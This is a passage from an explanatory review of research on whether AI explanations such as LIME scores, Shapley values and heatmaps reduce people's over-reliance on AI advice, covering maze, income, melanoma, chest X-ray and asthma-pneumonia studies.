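*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze experiment that is harder to reconcile with this cause. Some people received an AI's answer along with written directions that were tedious to follow. They accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. If the presence of an explanation were enough to create trust, they should have accepted more.

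### Shifted responsibility

People who can see how a system reached its answer may start to regard the system as the decision-maker and take less care. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw Shapley values for a few of the car's features alongside the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the model's inputs so that half of its advice was wrong.

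The paper counts two ways in which advice can change someone's answer. In a positive consultation, the person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. In a negative consultation, they give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. After the last car, participants answered questions about three attitudes:

- Perceived transparency is how clear they found the basis of the AI's recommendations.
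- Competence-based trust is how capable they thought the AI was of judging car prices.
- Attribution of responsibility is how far they held the AI, rather than themselves, responsible for the outcome.

People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. The researchers then estimated how this perceived transparency was related to negative consultations, which are harmful changes of mind. A positive number in the table means that higher perceived transparency was associated with more negative consultations.

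| Path from perceived transparency to negative consultations | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through competence-based trust | +0.21 |
| Through attribution of responsibility | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer made fewer harmful changes. But people who found it clearer also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Neither attitude had a detectable effect on positive consultations.

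The experiment assigned only the explanations at random. People reported their attitudes after they had finished, so someone who had often followed the AI may have called it competent and responsible to explain their own behavior. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with making harmful changes (0.105) and with holding the AI responsible (0.100), and in a group of 200, either correlation could be chance. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that people who hold an AI responsible follow more of its bad advice, but weak evidence that explanations make people follow that advice. The researchers propose reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but did not test this.

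### Misread displays, and how people decide to overrule

A display can also mislead people who know how models work. Krishna and colleagues found that the data scientists they surveyed often chose between conflicting explanations by intuition. Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions, to see how they used a single display (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2023). Nearly three quarters of the participants had often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts.

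Half the participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. They judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with an AI that was right about ten of them. For eight cases, they saw LIME scores as bars or highlighted words. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

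People overruled the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong intuition about the answer. For example, one participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored the AI's prediction of a low income. Others had an intuition about an input, such as that age should count for more than education. Others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable, such as a mistake on a similar case.

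The LIME displays interfered with the first kind of intuition. One participant complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another found themselves scanning the coloured words instead of reading the biography. In ten cases, people who had identified a profession correctly on their own changed their answer after seeing the highlights. In four of these, they followed the AI even though they thought the highlighted words were poor evidence. A few people also rejected a correct prediction because they disagreed with the exact weight of one input, even though a LIME score is only an approximation.

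The combined results for the two tasks show how often people ended up with the right answer:

| | With LIME scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right at first | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| AI wrong, person wrong at first | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| AI right, person right at first | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| AI right, person wrong at first | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

Overall, people were right 62.5% of the time with LIME scores, exactly as often as the AI, and 71% with similar cases. The clearest warning was seeing two similar cases that the AI had got wrong. People whose first answer was right kept it 13 of the 15 times they saw this warning.

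Nobody in this study saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the results cannot show whether LIME scores were worse than no explanation. The comparison also favours the similar cases, because they gave participants two true answers that the LIME display did not. A study of 26 people is also better suited to learning how people reason than to measuring how often they reason that way.

### Explanations chosen to persuade

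When several explanations of an output are available, someone can choose the one users will find most convincing. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) cites work by Lakkaraju and colleagues showing that explanations of older kinds of models could be designed to mislead even experts. In Fan and colleagues' own experiment with language models, people trusted wrong answers with deliberately misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones.

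A company that picks its display by asking users which one they find most helpful may unintentionally select the one that convinces them most often. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, people rated some explanations as more useful than a confidence score, although their decisions were no more accurate. Such selection cannot explain why people over-rely on LIME or SHAP displays in experiments, because nobody chose the individual scores to please them.

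### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and copy the answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

Some invented numbers illustrate the account. An AI that is right 80% of the time suggests which exit leads out of a maze and highlights a path to it. When the AI is wrong, the path crosses a wall. A right answer is worth 50 points to the user, who can do one of three things:

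- Copy the AI. This is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 points on average.
- Solve the maze alone. This is worth 50 points minus the effort of solving it.
- Check the path, and solve the maze only if the path is broken. This is worth 50 points minus the effort of checking and one fifth of the effort of solving.

| | Copy | Solve alone | Check the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (solving costs 2, checking 2) | 40 | **48** | 47.6 |
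| Hard maze (solving costs 20, checking 2) | 40 | 30 | **44** |
| Hard maze with written directions (solving costs 20, checking 15) | **40** | 30 | 31 |
| Hard maze, right answer worth only 10 (solving costs 20, checking 2) | **8** | −10 | 4 |

People solve the easy maze themselves and don't need the explanation. Without an explanation, they would copy the AI's answer on the hard maze, but the highlighted path makes checking it worthwhile. If the explanation is hard to follow or the reward is small, they still copy the answer.

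Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people in total. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests.

- In the first, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. A highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance on the small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, which was 50 squares wide.
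- In the second, 170 more people received the path as a list of words such as "left" and "up". They accepted more wrong answers on medium and large mazes than people who saw the highlighted path.
- In the third, 15 people saw the path turn blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong answer.
- In the fourth, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher.
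- In the fifth, 76 people showed how much money an explanation was worth to them. They valued it more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to understand.

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance even when nothing forces people to think. They are also the best evidence for any of the five causes, because the researchers varied the effort and the reward directly and registered most of their predictions in advance. Two predictions failed, both in the first study: that the highlighted path would also help on medium mazes, and that its effect on large mazes would depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough, but their account doesn't specify in advance how hard a task must be for an explanation to help.

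The account also doesn't easily explain why explanations sometimes make over-reliance worse. Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. If people had ignored the explanations because checking them wasn't worth the effort, their accuracy should have been the same as without them. Something else, such as taking the explanation as a sign of competence, must have increased over-reliance.

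Mazes are also unusual because a path that crosses a wall is visibly wrong. A loan officer looking at bars that show how much income and missed payments influenced a model's decision has no such clear sign of an error. A program that can colour the illegal part of a path blue could also simply reject the answer.

### A maze, a legal argument and a risk score

Fok and Weld generalize from this difference between tasks, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. Their paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and people with the AI failed to outperform at least one of the two. In the other three, people with the AI outperformed both even though they couldn't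 verify the answer, but so did people who saw only predictions and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they knew how the studies had turned out.

A maze fits the thesis well because it takes much longer to solve than to check. A path that stays within the walls proves that the exit can be reached, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it can't, because another route may exist. If someone wants to know which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them is not enough. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

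A legal argument falls somewhere in between. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that they can end their lease early and quotes the clause that allows it. A lawyer can quickly confirm that the clause exists and covers the tenant's situation. But the quotation doesn't rule out another clause or law that overrides it. Reasons for and against each reading of the lease would make the advice easier to check, as ChatGPT-5's reasons may have done for the law-test questions.

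Risk scores are the hardest outputs to verify. Suppose a model gives a defendant a 70% chance of reoffending and shows bars for how much age and previous arrests contributed. The bars may describe the calculation perfectly, but they can't confirm the score, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on things nobody recorded. Fok and Weld make the same point with two loan applicants who submit identical forms. One repays and the other defaults, and no explanation based on the forms could show which one would repay.

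An explanation can still expose a serious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, a wrong answer often comes with a plausible explanation. Second, an answer with a bad explanation may still be right, so a user who spots the fault has to work out the answer from scratch.

This thesis implies that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A valid path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, even if the AI found the exit some other way. But a developer who wants to know why the AI fails on other mazes needs to know how it actually searched.

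The similar cases in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that the thesis is too strict. Seeing what two similar people earn doesn't verify a third person's income, yet participants who saw such cases did better than either the AI or people working alone. The cases helped partly by showing where the AI tended to fail. An explanation may therefore help if it makes the answer easier to verify or the AI's reliability easier to judge.

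### Showing how the system did on similar cases

A simpler way to indicate reliability is to show how often the AI is right about people similar to the one being judged. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried this with 272 participants who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000. They trained a second model to predict the AI's errors and used it to sort the Californians into groups with similar error rates. The display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

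Participants each judged ten people for practice and then 40 for a bonus. After each judgment, they learned whether they had been right. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40.

| Help received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

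Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI, and the gain was between one and two decisions in 40. Showing accuracy on similar people worked no better than showing an ordinary confidence score, which is much easier to produce.

Both displays could also mislead. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the displayed figure was below 80% for four, which gave people good reason to doubt the answer, and above 80% for the other four. The next table compares people who saw each display with people who saw only the AI's answer. A value of 2 means the display doubled the odds of following the advice.

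| Odds of following the AI | With its confidence | With its accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong advice with a low figure | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong advice with a high figure | 2.8 | 1.9 |

People used the figures sensibly, so they did better when the figures were informative and worse when they were not. How much showing such figures helps in practice will depend on how often the system is confidently wrong.

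*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article by some of the same researchers, recommends showing doctors the AI's accuracy on similar cases. It appears to draw on the same experiment, and describes this display as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The earlier figures do not support that claim. People who saw accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow confidently wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's answer. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so the experiment is weak evidence about doctors.

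### Making people decide or wait first

Another approach leaves the explanation as it is and changes when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt snap judgements. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how well each would fit. One group had no AI, and two saw the suggestions and explanations at once, one of them with a note whenever the AI was uncertain. The other three groups faced an obstacle:

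- They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- They had to make a decision of their own before they saw it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image.

Taken together, the obstacles significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

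People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and liking and trusting them less. A company that chose its design by user ratings would therefore tend to choose the one that led to the most over-reliance. A doctor who reviewed 100 images a day would also spend 50 minutes waiting, at 30 seconds per image.

Obstacles may make people reject good advice as well as bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that those in the meal experiment also reduced reliance on correct suggestions. In the student dropout study, Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first answer were less willing to change it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 48% of the time. Deciding first also increased over-reliance compared with seeing the advice at once. Making people commit to an answer may therefore need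 testing on each new task before anyone depends on it.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the obstacles helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than people with a low one. An obstacle can give people time to think about an explanation, but they still need the motivation to do so.

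## Whether domain expertise protects against wrong advice

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, online workers or other members of the public. Professionals, by contrast, can often work out the answer without the AI. They also know which inputs ought to matter, so a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of an X-ray should make them doubt the AI's advice. Regulators have relied on this idea. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

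### Heatmaps over the wrong part of an X-ray

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) was to be the cause.

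Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. In six others, an AI rated how likely each disease was. Three of these six used a reasonably accurate model, and three used one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

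For the pneumonia example, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team thought these explanations made the fault obvious and had expected clinicians to notice it and stop relying on the model.

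Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report in the radiology trade press, gives their accuracy with each kind of help:

| | AI's ratings alone | AI's ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

If clinicians had ignored the biased model, their accuracy would have stayed at about 73%. Seeing its ratings lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps restored only about two. Even that recovery could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, but a gain of 7.2 points would still have left more than a third of the loss. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

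The biased model did depend on signs of age, so unfaithful heatmaps can't explain this result. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. A highlighted collarbone shows which part of the image the model used, but the doctor still has to work out that the model is estimating age and that its pneumonia rating is therefore worthless.

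Two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and fewer than a third had used a decision support tool before. Each saw at most three biased cases, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern. In an editorial in the same journal, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues warned that the time pressure of ordinary practice would probably make such errors worse.

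### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that doctors therefore supply the missing reason themselves. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the highlighted area will assume that the model responded to it, while one who finds nothing suspicious there cannot tell why the model reached its diagnosis.

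The researchers therefore built a system that detects features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of the disease. The display lists the features and outlines them on the image. The explanation is part of how the system decides, because the diagnosis follows from the listed features, but the network could still misidentify a feature.

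In the experiment, 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with both diagnoses and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnoses. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

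Explanations had a much clearer effect on attitudes. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the AI rose by about 18%. But this trust was not well calibrated. Although the explanations came with a statement of how certain the AI was, clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses about as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95 out of 10). They also accepted 67.9% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 63.0% without explanations. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, rejecting a wrong one meant choosing the right one, so the recovery rate fell from 37.0% to 32.1%, though this change could also be due to chance.

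Trust depended much more on whether the AI agreed with the clinician, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if it named the features they had picked out themselves. A shared reason is some evidence that a diagnosis is right, but an AI that repeats a clinician's mistake for the same reason will also seem especially trustworthy.

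*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for a later version of the system. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them showing melanomas. They first saw only the AI's diagnoses, then saw the same photographs at least two weeks later with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

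The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The model was more accurate, the display showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their trust and confidence after each case. But the dermatologists always saw the plain diagnoses first and the explanations second, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice or taking more care. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen before, which makes memory a less likely cause. The study did not include a second group that saw the plain diagnoses twice, which would have shown how much accuracy improves without explanations.

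The eye-tracking data show that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes rested on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 22.7 and 16.7. Dermatologists who follow wrong advice are therefore not necessarily careless, but they are likely to check a wrong diagnosis less carefully if they already agree with it.

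### When the explanation and the advice don't match

An explanation can be medically accurate or inaccurate whether the advice is right or wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested how each combination affects 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the images came with no explanation, a quarter with a heatmap, a quarter with a written reason and a quarter with both.

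Three radiologists rated the medical accuracy of every explanation, which is separate from its faithfulness. The researchers then gave each combination a name:

| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong advice | Misleading | Revealing |

Averaged over all the X-rays, people were about equally accurate with all four displays, but that average combined benefits and harms. When explanations were convincing or revealing, people who saw both a heatmap and a written reason were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw no explanation. Heatmaps made people 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation did when the explanations were confusing or misleading.

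Written reasons on their own did the least to help people recognise wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people who read only these reasons were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. Misleading reasons made people about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. A misleading reason might, for instance, correctly describe a cloudy patch in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

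Participants still ranked the written reasons highest. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the model with written reasons, although the researchers had made the two equally accurate.

The researchers chose the X-rays to cover the full range of explanation quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often an explanation would mislead a doctor in practice. Wrong advice generally came with less accurate explanations, which should help doctors recognise it. But the benefit depends on how reliably wrong advice comes with a less accurate explanation, as was also the case in the Linz mushroom experiments.

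### Defects that a heatmap can point to

The strongest evidence that heatmaps help professionals comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers at an electronics factory inspected products for defects in one experiment, and radiologists examined chest X-rays for lung lesions in another. Some participants saw only an AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap, so comparing the two groups isolates the heatmap's effect.

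Heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The type of task may explain why these results are so much better than Jabbour's. A defect or lesion is in a particular place, so an inspector or radiologist can check the highlighted spot, which is the kind of verification Fok and Weld consider essential. Diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure also requires the patient's history and laboratory results, so a highlighted area of an X-ray is not enough. The factory and radiology experiments also did not use deliberately biased models, so they are weaker evidence about how professionals respond to a systematic fault.

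Heatmaps can mislead doctors when a patient is healthy. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists check retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy unaided, with an AI's grades, and with both the grades and heatmaps. With both, the doctors were more accurate than when unaided on patients with the disease, but less accurate on patients without it. A heatmap may draw attention to harmless variation in a healthy eye and make it look like disease. For most cases, the heatmaps added nothing beyond the grades.

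### What the reviews count

Two recent reviews seem more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies of clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and had mixed effects in two.

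The count of improved decisions is hard to interpret because studies used different baselines. Some compared doctors who had explanations with doctors who had only the AI's advice. Others used doctors who had no AI as the baseline, so the measured gain includes the benefit of the advice itself. Ud Din and colleagues count as positive a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with the AI's prediction and a heatmap, but the same neurosurgeons had reached 87.7% with the prediction alone.

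Three of the studies in this section measured accuracy at each stage, so it is possible to separate the two effects:

| | No AI | AI's advice | Advice and explanation | Gain from advice | Further gain with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Clinicians, melanoma (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 2.9 | 1.5 |

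Most of each gain between the first and third columns (6.0, 7.0 and 4.4 points) came from the advice, but a reviewer who saw only those columns could count all three as successes for explanations. The further gains from explanations were not statistically significant for the neurosurgeons or the melanoma clinicians, and the hospital clinicians' results with and without heatmaps had widely overlapping margins of error. Explanations also made no significant difference in the pooled results for lay users.

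Counting studies also gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 33 of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias. The study they consider most rigorous had 118 participants who were not medical experts. Among the better studies of clinicians, one with 28 participants found that more detailed explanations of breast cancer assessments reduced accuracy. In another, 45 emergency doctors had an AI with heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

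Increased trust doesn't show that explanations helped, because clinicians may also trust wrong advice more. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's errors. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it got wrong.

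One of the two successful designs presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed clinicians similar cases. Neither simply highlighted inputs. Both studies were small, with 10 and 16 participants, but their results fit those of Chen and colleagues, whose participants did better with similar cases than with LIME scores.

The choice of cases can also inflate results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it could not have detected over-reliance.

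### The brain-scan trial

Both problems affect a result that received attention in October 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with an AI's predictions, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

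Compared with no AI, correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. A clinician who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with it. This figure covers only cases in which the advice was correct, and because the baseline is no AI, it doesn't show whether the annotations made clinicians more accurate than plain predictions would have. In the one direct comparison that Yesil reports between annotated and plain predictions, clinicians rated the annotated version slightly more useful.

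The trial also found that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Under-reliance can therefore be a danger too, but the result depends partly on how often the AI is right. In 50 scans, an AI with 80% accuracy gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so rejecting 10% of the right answers causes as many errors as accepting 40% of the wrong ones. With a less accurate AI, the same clinicians might lose more accuracy by accepting wrong advice.

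### Knowing the field and knowing the tool

Someone can be an expert in medicine without knowing how an AI tends to fail or how to read its explanations, as was the case for the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study had expertise in AI rather than medicine, but many of them still chose between conflicting explanations by intuition.

The evidence on medical expertise is mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors and 106 radiologists assessed X-rays with or without annotations. The annotations significantly improved the emergency and internal medicine doctors' diagnoses, but not the radiologists'. In the 2024 melanoma study, by contrast, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin, gained slightly more from explanations.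 Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnoses, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations.

These results may be compatible. Specialists can better check an explanation but have less to gain from one, because they already get more cases right. The form of the explanation also matters. Marking a spot on an X-ray can help a doctor who might have missed it, while a list of dermoscopic features helps only someone who knows what they mean.

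The 2025 melanoma study found no link between experience and the benefit of explanations, but it measured experience in years as a dermatologist. In the earlier study, clinicians reported how regularly they used dermoscopy and whether they took part in scientific work on it. Chanda and colleagues suggest this difference may explain the conflicting results. A dermatologist can practise for many years without becoming familiar with the terms the system uses in its explanations.

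There is much less evidence on whether experience with the tool protects against wrong advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study in which 41 doctors and pharmacists who often used decision support systems reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions with an AI. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones. They also tended to skip long or repetitive explanations, as many lay users do. The study is small and had no comparison group of inexperienced users, but it gives no sign that regular use of such systems is enough to prevent over-reliance.

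Experience with a particular AI might be more useful, because a doctor who sees the outcomes of many cases could learn where that AI goes wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to see whether this happens. Doctors may also be poor judges of whether they need training. In one study they reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood what they saw.

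## Whether users notice that a model uses the wrong inputs

A doctor who knows the right diagnosis does not need an explanation to see that a model's answer is wrong. Noticing that the model used the wrong inputs is harder, because they can still lead to a right answer. For example, the wolf classifier can label a wolf correctly because there is snow in the photo.

People can also learn to predict a model's answers without knowing what produces them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some participants accurately predicted a simulated AI's decisions from its explanations but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

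### Wolves, huskies and snow

To test whether people notice when a model relies on the wrong inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

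The researchers then showed ten photographs, with the classifier's predictions, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

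| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible basis | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions made the problem easier to notice. The students already knew about spurious correlations, both errors were clues that the model used the snow, and 12 students had guessed this before seeing the explanations. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs again, or from being asked the same question twice and suspecting that the first answer had missed something.

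*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger set of experiments, with 1,150 online workers, that again used wolves and huskies. Workers who saw heatmaps made from the image alone, with no information about the classifier, were worse at predicting its decisions than workers who saw no explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One had learned from newsgroup posts and relied on incidental words, such as those in authors' names and message headers. It scored 94.0% on other posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3% on religious websites. The other was trained after the researchers removed many of those words from the data, and it scored 88.6% on the newsgroups and 69.0% on the websites. Workers who compared the two models' explanations side by side were good at picking the one that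 did better on the websites, even though it did worse on the newsgroups. Their task was easier than judging a single model, because they only had to decide which of two lists of words looked worse.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known real case, a project from the mid-1990s. The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

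*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account by a member of the project, points out that people don't need a medical background to question the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The team took the rule to doctors, who decided after some thought that the pattern was probably real. Because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, they had admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

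Ordinary testing would miss the problem, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with asthma who stay at home, but intensive care cuts the death rate for asthmatic patients to 5%. The hospital's records will show death rates of 10% without asthma and 5% with it. A model that learns this pattern will also be accurate on held-out patients, because they received the same care. But if the hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit, the hospital will send asthmatic patients home, and four times as many of them will die.

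The project's neural networks were more accurate than its simpler models, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew several ways to fix this, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with a separate readable curve for each input, on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model learned the asthma pattern again. Its curves also showed that patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain had a lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

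This is good evidence that people can find a serious fault by reading a model. But it doesn't come from an experiment, and nobody knows how many bad patterns the readers overlooked. The pneumonia model also had only 56 terms. The paper's other model, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000. For that one, the researchers looked at predictions for three patients instead of examining the whole model.

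Treatment can mislead image classifiers in the same way. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, a classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model could do well in testing but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

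### Faults that researchers planted

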